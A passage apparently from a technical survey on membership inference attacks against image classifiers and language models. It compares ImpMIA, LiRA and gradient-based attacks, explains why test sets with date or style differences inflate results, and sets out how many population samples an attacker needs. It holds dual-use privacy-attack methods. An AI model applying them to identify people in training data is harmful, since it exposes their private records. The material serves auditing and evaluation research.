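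| Share of the training set in the pool | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.81 | 6.80% |
| 75% | 0.81 | 5.49% |
| 50% | 0.81 | 5.34% |
| 25% | 0.79 | 3.49% |
| 10% | 0.75 | 3.01% |

ImpMIA loses accuracy much more gradually than IHA when less of the training set is available. It keeps most of its TPR with half of the training set, and almost half of its TPR with a tenth. With only a tenth, it has no advantage over LiRA, which had a TPR of 2.98% and a higher AUC (0.80).

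Adding non-members to the pool weakens the attack less than leaving out members does. When Golbari and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 pool to 250,000 images, ten times the size of the training set, the attack's TPR at 0.01% FPR was 3.00%, compared with 0.54% for LiRA. An attacker who is unsure where the training data came from should therefore choose a broad pool over a narrow one.

ImpMIA took 12 to 16 hours on one H200 GPU for pools of 50,000 to 80,000 images, while training 256 shadow models for LiRA took about 48 hours. ImpMIA doesn't need shadow models for each attack, but Golbari and colleagues chose its settings by testing it on models whose members they knew. They used the same settings in every scenario and for two other architectures, so an attacker might be able to reuse them. For a very different kind of model, the attacker would probably need to train a few models to tune the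 attack.

ImpMIA suits an auditor who has the weights and a register from which the developer chose the training records, such as the kidney clinic's list of 40,000 patients. An outsider can also use it if the developer published the weights and took the training data from a collection the outsider can obtain. The outsider needs the complete labelled records, because the gradients depend on both the features and the diagnosis. Even then, the attack confidently identifies only a small share of the members, and a patient it doesn't flag may still have been in the training set.

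## Checking whether the attack works

High accuracy doesn't show that an attack can identify members. The attack may flag far too many non-members as members, or the members and non-members in the test may differ for reasons unrelated to training. An auditor has to rule out both problems before relying on the result.

### An attacker who already knows most of the answers

Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, reproduced the attack of Nasr and colleagues on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. On DenseNet, the attack's balanced accuracy was only 66.7%, because it wrongly labelled 65% of the non-members as members. Its overall accuracy was 87.7% and its TPR was 98.3%, but the test contained five members for every non-member, so labelling every image a member would have given an accuracy of 83.3%.

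In their own experiments, they gave the attacker the weights, unlimited queries and the membership status of up to 80% of the records. On CIFAR-100 this means up to 40,000 known members, compared with 25,000 in Nasr and colleagues' experiments. The attacker only had to classify the remaining records, using one kind of signal at a time:

- the output probabilities
- the activations of the last hidden layer
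- the weight gradient, reduced to seven numbers (the L1 and L2 norms, the largest and smallest absolute entries, the mean, and two measures of the shape of the distribution)
- the input gradient, reduced to the same seven numbers

For the gradients, they fitted a logistic regression. For the outputs and activations, they mostly tried neural networks and two methods based on decision trees, and reported the best result, so those figures may be slightly too high.

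Models usually classify training records correctly more often than new ones, so a correct prediction is weak evidence of membership. To find out whether the other signals add anything, Rezaei and Liu scored the attacks separately on correctly classified and misclassified records. The table gives the attack accuracy on correctly classified records, with the FPR in brackets.

| Model | Outputs | Activations | Weight gradient | Input gradient |
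|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 50.0% (50.2%) | 47.6% (59.7%) | 52.1% (42.8%) | 53.2% (34.5%) |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 50.5% (91.9%) | 51.3% (58.5%) | 51.9% (41.4%) | 51.8% (39.4%) |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 51.8% (91.6%) | 52.7% (47.6%) | 52.8% (21.8%) | 49.9% (36.3%) |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 54.0% (81.2%) | 53.1% (51.3%) | 54.9% (16.4%) | 54.4% (13.3%) |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 55.1% (83.1%) | 55.4% (52.5%) | 57.7% (31.5%) | 56.7% (31.5%) |
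| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 54.0% (83.7%) | 51.5% (52.9%) | 53.0% (37.7%) | 54.3% (29.7%) |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 60.6% (77.2%) | 61.7% (43.5%) | 69.7% (8.0%) | 70.2% (6.1%) |
| InceptionV3, ImageNet | 50.0% (45.5%) | 57.8% (42.6%) | 49.3% (42.5%) | 52.1% (48.9%) |
| Xception, ImageNet | 50.7% (50.4%) | 57.4% (43.9%) | 53.5% (36.5%) | 53.3% (48.1%) |

Most of these attacks barely beat guessing, even though the attacker already knew whether most of the samples were members. The clear exception is DenseNet on CIFAR-100, where attacks using either gradient were over 9 points more accurate than those using the outputs and cut the FPR from 77% to 8% or less. On ImageNet, the gradients were close to useless, while the activations did slightly better. The results also vary a lot within each experiment. For the weight gradient on InceptionV3, the accuracy is 49.3% ± 12 points, probably because it differs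 between classes.

An attack can score well on misclassified records without identifying any members. The attack on DenseNet's outputs was correct for 98% of the images the model misclassified on CIFAR-100 and 100% on CIFAR-10. But DenseNet misclassified only ten of its training images on CIFAR-100 and none on CIFAR-10, so an attacker can get these scores by calling every misclassified image a non-member.

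Rezaei and Liu also compared the output attack with the simple rule that a record is a member if the model classifies it correctly. They conclude that even their best attacks barely beat this rule, and they report 72.0% accuracy for it on CIFAR-100 DenseNet. That figure seems to be wrong. The model classified 99.98% of its training images and 82.8% of the test images correctly, so the rule's balanced accuracy is only 58.6%, clearly below the output attack's 66.7%.

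They mainly studied image classifiers, and expected that data with fewer features might give different results. They excluded from their conclusions generative models, which can memorise whole records, and attackers who interfere with training. They noted that outliers may be easier to identify, which Carlini and colleagues later confirmed by adding 1,000 unusual images to CIFAR-10's training data. Images from a slightly different source were easier to detect than ordinary ones, and images with deliberately wrong labels were much easier.

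The paper's results support its title for typical records in most of these models, but the DenseNet result shows that gradients can reveal a lot about membership. The paper doesn't show whether an attacker could identify a few training records with near certainty, because its main results use thresholds chosen for overall accuracy.

### What a flag means when members are rare

Suppose an attacker uses the weight-gradient attack on DenseNet. If the 69.7% is balanced accuracy, which is what Rezaei and Liu say they report, it is the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR. The TPR is therefore

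2 × 0.697 − 1 + 0.080 = 0.474

or about 47%. The attack finds nearly half of the correctly classified members and wrongly flags 8% of the correctly classified non-members. How many of the flagged records are really members depends on how common members are among the candidates:

odds that a flagged record is a member = (members ÷ non-members) × (TPR ÷ FPR)

Here TPR ÷ FPR is about 5.9. The next table applies the formula to 1,000 candidates.

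| Members among 1,000 candidates | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flagged records that are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (a typical test set) | 237 | 40 | 86% |
| 250 (the kidney clinic's register) | 119 | 60 | 66% |
| 10 | 4.7 | 79 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 80 | 0.6% |

If one in every 1,000 candidates is a member, more than 99% of the people the attack flags are non-members. A flag makes membership about six times as likely as before, but it is not proof. For even half of the flagged people to be members, the TPR would have to be about 1,000 times the FPR. At a TPR of 47%, that requires an FPR below 0.05%.

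The share of members is often unknown. The kidney hospital's auditor can look it up, but an outsider with a list of local patients may not know whether a quarter of them or one in a thousand were in the training data. Rezaei and Liu see no practical way to estimate this share for natural images. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the open language model OLMo 2, reports the share of flagged documents that are members, assuming a stated prevalence, alongside the AUC and the TPR at low FPR. Stating the prevalence lets readers see which assumption the share of flagged documents depends on.

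### Scores at very low false positive rates

The TPR and FPR don't depend on how common members are, which is one reason Carlini and colleagues recommend them over the share of flagged records that are members. They also found that average accuracy can rank attacks in the wrong order. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results for a target model with a test accuracy above 90%.

| Attack | Balanced accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
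|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the loss | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Classifier trained on shadow models' outputs | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Loss with a separate threshold for each image | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| Attack that judges only the most unusual images | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The attack on unusual images has the lowest accuracy because it makes no confident guess about 90% of the images. But unlike the loss attack, it reliably identifies some members.

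Carlini and colleagues looked at the loss attack's most confident guesses to find out why. Only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss were members, while all of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members, so the attack gets its accuracy from identifying non-members. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* attributes high false positive rates to the many non-members that are easy to classify. One remedy is to take a record's score and subtract the score it gets from models trained without it. According to the review, this improves attacks based on gradient norms as well as those based on the loss.

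At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA's TPR is 84 times its FPR, so if one in 1,000 candidates were a member, about 8% of the flagged images would be members. At an FPR of 0.001%, LiRA still found 2.2% of members, and with the same share of members among the candidates, 69% of the flagged images would be members. The 69% is a rough estimate because Carlini and colleagues ran ten tests with about 25,000 non-members each, so an FPR of 0.001% corresponds to only two or three false positives across all ten.

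An auditor therefore needs many non-members to measure a low FPR. With 1,000 of them, an FPR of 0.1% means a single false positive. The hospital would need about 10,000 files from outside the training set to base the threshold on ten false positives. The score also has to distinguish between the most suspicious records. *LeakBoost* had to modify an earlier attack that scored each image by how much it had to be altered to change the model's prediction. The original score was often exactly 0 or 1, which made it hard to set a threshold for a given FPR, so *LeakBoost* used the L2 norm of the alteration instead.

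### Whether gradients help at low false positive rates

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether an attacker with the weights could do better. In two attacks, LiRA and a simple threshold, they replaced the model's confidence with the norm of the gradient. The AUC rose in both, but they saw no improvement at low FPR.

One likely reason is that easy non-members have small gradients as well as low losses. But this can't be the whole explanation, because LiRA already accounts for how easy each record is.

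*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) takes a similar view of white-box attacks in general. It describes their gains as marginal and gives this as one reason why black-box attacks remain the standard benchmark. Other white-box results are more mixed:

| White-box attack | Target | FPR | Black-box TPR | White-box TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer norms (Pang and colleagues) | Diffusion model, CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 2.1% (loss) | 82.9% |
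| Reordered shadow models (Cretu and colleagues) | Small network, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 7.2% (outputs) | 12.3% |
| Inverse Hessian Attack (Suri and colleagues) | Small network, Purchase-100 | 0.1% | 1.0% (LiRA) | 7.5% |
| ImpMIA (Golbari and colleagues) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 5.3% (LiRA) | 1.5% |

The first two comparisons are the most informative because the white-box and black-box attackers had the same data. In the other two, the attackers had different knowledge, and ImpMIA did better than LiRA when LiRA's assumptions did not hold.

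Gradients can clearly help at low FPR, but the largest gain was on diffusion models trained on each image hundreds of times. For an ordinary image classifier, an auditor should expect a small gain or none until a test shows otherwise. A higher AUC isn't enough evidence of a useful gain, because in Carlini and colleagues' experiment the improvement came entirely at false positive rates too high for the attack to be useful.

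### When the classifier learns the wrong difference

Suppose the kidney hospital stopped collecting training data in 2023, and the auditor uses patients who arrived later as known non-members. If the laboratory switched to a new blood test in 2024, the new values will change the model's activations. A classifier trained on those activations can separate the two groups almost perfectly by recognising which blood test was used. It would score just as well on a model trained on none of these patients.

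This problem is common because later records are the easiest known non-members to find. It affected most of the standard test sets in research on language models. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built "blind" attacks that use only the text, not the model. They compared these with the best published attacks on eight test sets, six of which are in the table.

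| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia, split by date) | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (books, split by date) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg (old books, split by upload date) | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
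| LAION-MI (image captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |

One blind attack on WikiMIA only checked whether the latest date in a text was before 2023, and it found 52.3% of members at 5% FPR. A classifier that counts words found more. Checking whether a paper cited only work from before 2022 was enough to separate all earlier arXiv papers from those of one month.

The creators of some test sets had tried to prevent this. The Gutenberg set contains only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but the website had changed the standard text at the start of its files, including a link whose ending changed from ".htm" to ".html". Even after Das and colleagues removed the formatting, the blind attack found 16.6% of members at 1% FPR. In LAION-MI, the non-members were captions translated into English by software that never produces certain characters, such as non-breaking spaces, so any caption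 containing one of those characters was a member.

The blind attacks had an advantage, because Das and colleagues trained most of them on labelled texts, while many of the published attacks used no labels. White-box attacks usually train on labelled texts too, so the comparison is especially relevant to them. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) measured an AUC of 0.988 to 0.994 on WikiMIA with a classifier whose only input is which words a text contains. The attacks on gradients, attention and hidden states described earlier scored between 0.90 and 0.99 on the same test set. Those scores are therefore no evidence that the model's internals reveal membership, but they don't show that the attacks fail either, since an attack could detect both membership and the dates of the texts.

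The most useful words for telling members from non-members in WikiMIA were years. In BookMIA they were fragments such as "didn" and "wasn", because the newer books tended to use contractions differently. In a set of arXiv abstracts without dates, words such as "training" and "github" still gave an AUC of 0.60, probably because research topics had changed.

Updating the dates doesn't solve the problem. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) uses WikiMIA-24, a version with a later cutoff, and acknowledges that this test set probably has the same flaw. The paper includes such test sets because few alternatives exist for commercial models whose training data is secret.

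The same mistake can lead to false accusations outside research. Wu and Cao describe a method that trains a classifier to separate suspected training data from data the developer certainly did not use. If the classifier also works on fresh examples from the two groups, the user concludes that the suspected data was in the training set. Wu and Cao warn that irrelevant differences between the groups can produce many false positives. For example, a newspaper that compared its old articles with this year's would probably conclude that almost any model had trained on its archive, whether or not it had.

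### Removing overlap can create a new difference

A random split made before training avoids differences in date and style. The Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models, has such a split. Meeus and colleagues found that their word classifier scored close to 0.5 on almost every part of it.

But the random split has a different weakness. Texts on the internet repeat each other, so many non-members contain passages that the model did train on. The creators of MIMIR therefore removed the non-members that overlapped most with the training data. Those that remained were less typical, and the word classifier could recognise some of them:

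| Source of text | Random split | Over 80% overlap removed | Over 20% overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Medical papers | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Maths problems | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Computer code | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

The figures are AUCs. The last two columns show the hardest and easiest versions on which Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues tested their probes. On medical papers from the easiest version, the probes scored 0.98, but a classifier without access to the model scored 0.78. Meeus and colleagues recommend the 80% version without the computer code. With the code removed, eleven published attacks that use only the model's outputs scored between 0.47 and 0.54 on that version.

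### Newer test sets with better matched non-members

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets a random split without removing anything. Developers shuffle the data before training, so texts used early in training come from the same distribution as texts used later. If the developer published a copy of the model from partway through training, the texts used before that point are members and the later ones are non-members. For Pythia, the paper uses the copy from step 97,000, near the end of the first pass over the data.

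Wang and colleagues trained several blind classifiers on 4,000 texts from each group, and none had an AUC above 0.505. Six published attacks also performed close to chance on models with up to 2.8 billion weights, with AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 and a standard error of about 0.013. One of them, MoPe, needs white-box access because it adds random noise to the weights and measures how the loss changes. It found 2.5% of members at 1% FPR on the smallest model but only 0.6% on the largest. With 30 combinations of attack and model, one result like the 2.5% could be due to chance. They didn't test attacks that train a classifier on gradients or activations, so we don't know whether those would do better on this split.

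In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched members and non-members. They took non-members from the same sources as OLMo 2's training data, removed any that shared 20% or more of their 13-word sequences with that data, and then searched for members with similar dates, quality scores and word frequencies. A word classifier had an average AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. The best of 18 attacks reached 0.68, much higher than in *CheckMIABench*.

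The choice of texts explains at least part of this difference. One of the best attacks, which compares the loss with how much a compression program can shrink the text, scored 0.59 on pre-training data and 0.78 on data from a later training stage. Shi and colleagues attribute the higher score to carefully selected maths problems, which were much easier to detect than other texts. Removing overlapping non-members may also have made the task easier, either by making membership clearer or by introducing a difference that a word classifier can't detect.

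They also built a version of the test set with mismatched groups. The AUC of attacks that train no classifier changed by up to 0.42, so the same problem affects a simple threshold on the model's outputs. Attacks that train a classifier were less accurate on types of text they hadn't trained on.

Another solution is to plant artificial texts. The developers of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained it on synthetic passages repeated 10, 100 or 1,000 times, and an auditor can generate as many non-members as needed in the same way. When Meeus and colleagues ran existing attacks on the passages repeated 1,000 times, the best one scored 0.70 by comparing the model's loss with another model's. A probe on hidden activations scored 0.48, no better than guessing. This is only one probe, and artificial passages may be unlike real text, but the result shows that access to activations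 doesn't guarantee an advantage, even for text repeated many times in training.

### A checklist for testing an attack

- **Test on records that the attack did not train on.** Use a third set to choose the settings, and keep related records together. When Das and colleagues made sure that no author appeared in both the training and test data, the AUC of their blind attack on BookMIA fell from 0.914 to 0.803. A hospital should likewise put all of a patient's files on the same side of the split.
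- **Run a baseline that never sees the model.** Train a classifier on the raw records with the same membership labels. If its AUC is clearly above 0.5, the two groups differ, and the attack's score is not evidence of leakage. A result near 0.5 is reassuring but not conclusive, so try more than one kind of classifier.
- **Give a black-box attack the same samples.** The difference between the two scores shows how much the gradients or activations add. The baseline should also be a strong one. For fine-tuned language models, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, compare the model's loss with that of the original model over short stretches of text and count how often the result suggests membership. Across eleven datasets, this found 14.6% of members at 1% FPR, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier attack, and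 it needs no known members.
- **Repeat the experiment and report the uncertainty.** In *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026), a classifier that combines many signals found 30.77% of members at 1% FPR, while a simplified version of LiRA found none. The TPRs reported for this comparison are all multiples of 1/13, so the test probably had only 13 members, of whom the classifier found four. If so, the 95% confidence interval for its TPR runs from about 9% to 61%.

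## How many population samples are needed, and how similar they must be

A gradient norm means little until the attacker knows what the model does with records it has never seen, and population samples show this. Suppose someone downloads the kidney model and has 1,000 files from a similar hospital. They compute the gradient norm on each file and find that ten have a norm below 0.3. Flagging only patients with a norm below 0.3 should then give an FPR of about 1%. (Only ten files determine this threshold, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%.)

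Other uses, such as training shadow models or running GLiR, need more data. Haghifam and colleagues found that the number of samples an attacker needs in principle can be far larger than the number in the training set.

### Attacking a noisy average

They studied something much simpler than a neural network. Each of n records is a list of d numbers from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The data holder publishes

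a = (sum of the records) / n + ρZ

where Z is random noise with the same covariance as the records. Even without noise, the average would miss μ by about 1/√n standard deviations in each entry. The constant ρ gives the extra error on the same scale, so ρ = 0.1 adds a tenth of a standard deviation. The attacker receives a, one record x and some population samples. They only have to do slightly better than guessing, with a TPR of at least 51% and an FPR of at most 49%.

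An attacker who knew μ and Σ exactly would use the score

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

which measures whether the record and the published average differ from the population mean in the same direction. A non-member scores 0 on average. A member scores d/n on average, because its own deviation makes up 1/n of the sum. The standard deviation of the score is about √(d(1/n + ρ²)), so the gap between members and non-members is about √(d/(n + n²ρ²)) standard deviations. With no noise this is √(d/n), the same as for GLiR. Even a fully informed attacker therefore needs records with at least about n + n²ρ² entries.

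The main theorem shows that an attacker who has to learn μ and Σ from samples needs on the order of n + n²ρ² population samples, and longer records don't reduce that number. If the attacker already knows the covariance, about min(n, 1/ρ²) samples are enough. The table gives these sample counts for n = 10,000, ignoring constants, with records about as long as the fully informed attacker needs.

| Extra error ρ | Samples needed, covariance unknown | Samples needed, covariance known |
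|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 million | 100 |

Noise has opposite effects in the two columns. An attacker who knows Σ only has to estimate μ. With m samples, the variance of that estimate is 1/m of a record's variance. The estimation error stops mattering once its variance is smaller than that of the published average, which is 1/n + ρ² of a record's variance. At ρ = 0.1, the published average is noisy enough that a rough estimate from 100 samples is sufficient.

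### Why the covariance takes so many samples

As in GLiR, Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of high-variance directions. Suppose no noise is added and each of the 10,000 records has 10,000 uncorrelated measurements, one with a variance of 10,000 and the rest with a variance of 1. The score above separates members from non-members by about one standard deviation. Without Σ⁻¹, chance agreement on the high-variance measurement outweighs all the others, and the gap shrinks to 0.02 standard deviations.

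An attacker would spot a single measurement like this in a few samples, so the proof uses populations with more high-variance directions than the attacker has samples. Each direction is a combination of many measurements. Every sample reveals at most one more direction, and the directions the attacker misses hide the signal. Estimating the score directly, without first learning the whole covariance matrix, also takes about d samples.

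### Why common attacks stop improving

Most attacks compute a score, such as the loss, from the record and the model alone, and use population samples only to choose the threshold. To set a threshold for an FPR of 5%, for example, an attacker can retrain the model a fixed number of times on n samples each. Beyond some multiple of n, extra samples bring no further improvement. In practice, attackers often train all their shadow models on overlapping subsets of a pool of about 2n samples.

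In the noisy-average problem, the best score depends on μ and Σ, so an attack that uses samples only to set the threshold can fail where one that also uses them to compute the score succeeds. Haghifam and colleagues conclude that current audits may underestimate the risk from an attacker with plenty of data. GLiR is a partial exception to the usual practice of using samples only for the threshold, because its score includes an estimated covariance matrix.

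Despite this result, an attacker may need fewer than a million files to attack the kidney model. A network's weights are not an average of its training records, and training lowers the loss on members, which an attacker can detect without knowing any covariance. The theorem is also a worst-case result, showing only that no single attack with too few samples works for every normal distribution and every way of adding noise. A particular population may be much easier to attack. For example, real patients' measurements have familiar correlations, some of which an attacker could know in advance.

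The table shows how the requirement grows, but not how many files a real attacker would have to collect, because Haghifam and colleagues didn't try to find the best constants. The example that completes the proof assumes that n + n²ρ² is at least 10¹⁹, and shows only that 6 × 10⁻⁶ (n + n²ρ²) samples are too few.

### A small pool makes an attack look stronger

An auditor can also overestimate the risk by using too few samples. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) examines the usual practice of drawing every shadow model's training set from one pool. These training sets overlap, so the models are more alike than models trained on fresh data would be. Their scores on a given record therefore vary less, which makes members and non-members look easier to tell apart than they are.

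If each training set has N records and the pool has M, the variance shrinks to about 1 − N/M of its true value. With the common choice of N/M = 0.5, the gap measured in standard deviations is √2 times too large. A true AUC of 0.70 would then appear as 0.77. With a pool ten times the size of the training set, it would appear as 0.71.

Jälkö and colleagues checked this on 100 records from a table of census data and 100 from a set of medical images. The average AUC was too high on both, and the error grew with N/M, the training set's share of the pool. Dividing the observed variance by 1 − N/M removed much of the error. On the census data it tended to overcorrect when N/M was large, probably because some of the variance comes from randomness in training, which doesn't depend on the pool. An auditor can separate the two sources of variance by repeating the experiment with a different N/M, but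 this requires training more models.

### Samples from another source

More samples don't help much if they differ too much from the target's training data. *CINIC-10* combines labelled images from CIFAR-10 with ImageNet images of the same ten classes. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) describes a test in which the target trained on the ImageNet part and the attacker had only the CIFAR part, with 30,000 images in each. Four attacks that use shadow models had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.67 when the attacker's images came from the same mixture as the target's. With the mismatch, all four fell to between 0.50 and 0.51, so a different image source was enough to defeat the attacks even though the classes were the same.

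Combining six runs of each attack raised the AUC back to 0.78–0.80. This is a surprisingly large recovery for attacks that were individually no better than guessing, so an auditor should reproduce it before relying on it. At an FPR of 0.1%, the best combination still found only 1.1% of members.

Golbari and colleagues found a smaller loss for LiRA, but their attacker's pool also contained images from the right source. For the kidney model, how well the other hospital's data match depends on whether it uses the same laboratory equipment and codes diagnoses the same way.

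A mismatch can also make the attack flag non-members as members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* tests thresholds chosen only from shadow models, since a real attacker has no labelled records from the target. Even with data from the right distribution, the false positive rate (FPR) differed from the intended one. When at most 10% of candidates were members, the share of flagged records that were members often fell well below its previous level of nearly 100%. The paper also cites evidence that slight differences between shadow and target models raise the FPR.

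### When a whole class is missing

Some auditors can't get any samples of the records they care about most. For example, someone checking whether an image model was trained on child sexual abuse material can't legally collect such images to train an attack. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (Thaker, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers in this position. In the hospital's case, the missing class might be a rare disease that no other clinic in the region treats.

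In the main experiments, the target was a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on half of either CINIC-10 or CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-100's classes grouped into 20 larger ones. The attacker had the other half with one class removed, and had to identify which samples of the missing class were in the target's training data.

LiRA with 16 shadow models did about as well as a single threshold for all images, and sometimes worse. A shadow model trained on no images of a class gives that class a probability close to zero. Any higher probability from the target model then looks like evidence of membership, whether or not the image is a member.

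Thaker and colleagues compared this with quantile regression, an earlier method that needs no shadow models:

1. Run the population samples through the target and record a score for each. Here the score is the gap between the target's two highest class scores, so the attacker doesn't need to know the true label.
2. Train a separate network to look at an image and predict the score that only 1% of similar non-members would exceed.
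3. Flag an image as a member if its actual score is higher than the prediction.

In theory, training penalizes the network in step 2 by 0.99 for each point its prediction is too low and by 0.01 for each point it is too high. The total penalty is smallest when 99 scores are below the prediction for every one above it. A network is hard to train reliably this way, so it instead predicts a mean and a standard deviation. If it predicts a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the threshold for a 1% FPR is 4 + 2.33 × 1.5, or about 7.5.

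The quantile regression network can learn, for example, that blurred images usually get low scores, and apply this to a class it has never seen. On CIFAR-100, quantile regression found an average of 3.8% of the missing class's members at 1% FPR, compared with 1.4% for LiRA. For one class, it found 11 times as many members as LiRA. But each missing class had only about 500 non-members, so a 1% FPR means about five false positives, and the average is much more reliable than the result for that one class. On CINIC-10, the advantage over LiRA was small.

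The method also worked with much larger gaps in the attacker's data. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it found about 3.8% of members from the missing classes at 1% FPR, whether 100 or 900 classes were missing. In a separate test, the attacker had every class but only ten images of each, and the TPR was 3.9%. Having about 40 times as much data, an average of 401 images per class, only slightly more than doubled the TPR, to 9.0%.

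The results were similar for other kinds of data. With a tenth of the classes missing, quantile regression found up to twice as many members as RMIA (another attack based on shadow models) on Texas hospital stays, and up to six times as many on newsgroup posts. On the image datasets, no attack was clearly best by AUC, so the benefit there is mostly at low FPR.

The network in step 2 turns each image into a list of features. According to a theorem in the paper, the predicted thresholds keep their intended FPR on average if a weighted sum of these features gives the ratio between how common an image is among the tested records and how common it is among the attacker's samples. Roughly, the missing class has to resemble a mixture of things the attacker has seen. Thaker and colleagues found that this condition was furthest from true on CINIC-10, where the attack was also weakest, but they checked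 it using only two feature dimensions.

The theorem doesn't cover how many members the attack finds. An attacker with no records from the missing class also can't check that the FPR is 1%. The tests used only the target's outputs, but an auditor with the weights could try predicting a threshold for the gradient norm the same way.

### Synthetic samples

An attacker who can't find suitable samples might generate them. For language models this can fail badly, because a language model writes by choosing tokens it considers probable, which gives the text a low loss. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (Naseh and Mireshghallah, 2025) measured the effect on GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion weights. The paper kept the first 30 tokens of each non-member in MIMIR and had a language model write the rest. The table gives the AUC on Wikipedia texts for the loss attack and for the attack that compares the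 loss with the text's compressed size.

| Source of the non-members | Loss | Loss and compressed size |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-Neo itself | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Llama 2 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.65 |

An AUC far below 0.5 means that the loss attack ranks generated text as more likely to be a member than the real members. This happens even when the target model didn't generate the text. An attacker who used these texts to set a loss threshold would make it too strict and miss most members.

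The compression attack has the opposite problem. Its AUC rises from 0.62 to 0.96 when only the non-members change, which suggests that it, too, is detecting generated text, although Naseh and Mireshghallah describe it as more robust because its AUC stays above 0.5. A threshold based on generated samples would be too lenient and would flag many human-written non-members.

Some recent methods try to correct for these differences. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) combined weak evidence from many records to test whether a model had trained on a whole collection of texts. They first showed that even real samples can differ too much for this test. They shuffled one blogger's posts, fine-tuned a Pythia model on some of them, and compared two groups of posts that the model had not seen. The test wrongly identified one group as training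 data, with a p-value of 0.002 or less, although a classifier given only the text could barely tell the groups apart (AUC between 0.52 and 0.59). Each post has its own topic and vocabulary, and the problem grew when they took more passages from each post.

Their solution is to train a text generator on the suspect collection and have it complete passages from that collection. They then train two classifiers to separate the real passages from the generated ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the target model's membership signals. Only the second classifier's advantage over the first counts as evidence that the target model was trained on the collection. This correction is essential because generated text is often easy to recognise. When they instead asked GPT-4 to paraphrase the posts, a text classifier reached an AUC of 0.99, partly because words such as "remarkable" and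 "moreover" were too common in the paraphrases.

*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) estimates what share of an image collection a generator was trained on. It creates non-members by having another image generator redraw each picture. This second generator must differ in type from the target, because a diffusion model's pictures have an unusually low loss on other diffusion models. Generated pictures also contain fine artefacts that real ones lack, so the method compresses and reconstructs the suspect pictures with the second generator's software to give them the same artefacts.

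With 1,000 pictures, the estimated share was off by about 6 percentage points on average for one large model. The whole procedure took about 43 minutes on one GPU, whereas training a single shadow model would have taken over 1,500 hours. An estimate for a whole collection doesn't show which pictures are members.

An attacker can also generate variations of the tested record and compare the model's scores on them with its score on the original. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) lists several attacks of this kind on language models, including one for attackers with no samples from the training distribution. The variations must be as natural as the original, or the attack may detect the editing instead of membership.

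### What an auditor should report

Auditors should report how many population samples they used, where and when the samples were collected, and which groups are missing. For the kidney model, they might report that they used 12,000 files from two nearby hospitals, including 3,000 to set the threshold, and that none of the files came from patients with a certain rare disease. If they trained shadow models, they should also report the size of the pool and of each training set, so that readers can correct for overlap.

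The auditor should then repeat the attack with half and a quarter of the samples. If the TPR is still rising when all the samples are used, an attacker with more data would probably do better. If it has levelled off, that shows only that this attack doesn't benefit from more samples.

Testing with shifted samples is just as important. The auditor can set the threshold using files from only one of the outside hospitals, or leave out one disease, and then measure the FPR on the kidney hospital's own known non-members. If a threshold meant to give a 1% FPR gives 5%, an outsider with similar data would falsely accuse five times as many people as intended. The auditor should report this result alongside the one from the hospital's own files, which an outsider would not normally have.

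## Who can realistically hold known training samples

Wu and Cao object that an attacker who has the whole training set has no reason to infer membership. The objection seems to also apply to any attack that starts from known members, since someone who could get 5,000 of the kidney model's training files could presumably get the other 5,000.

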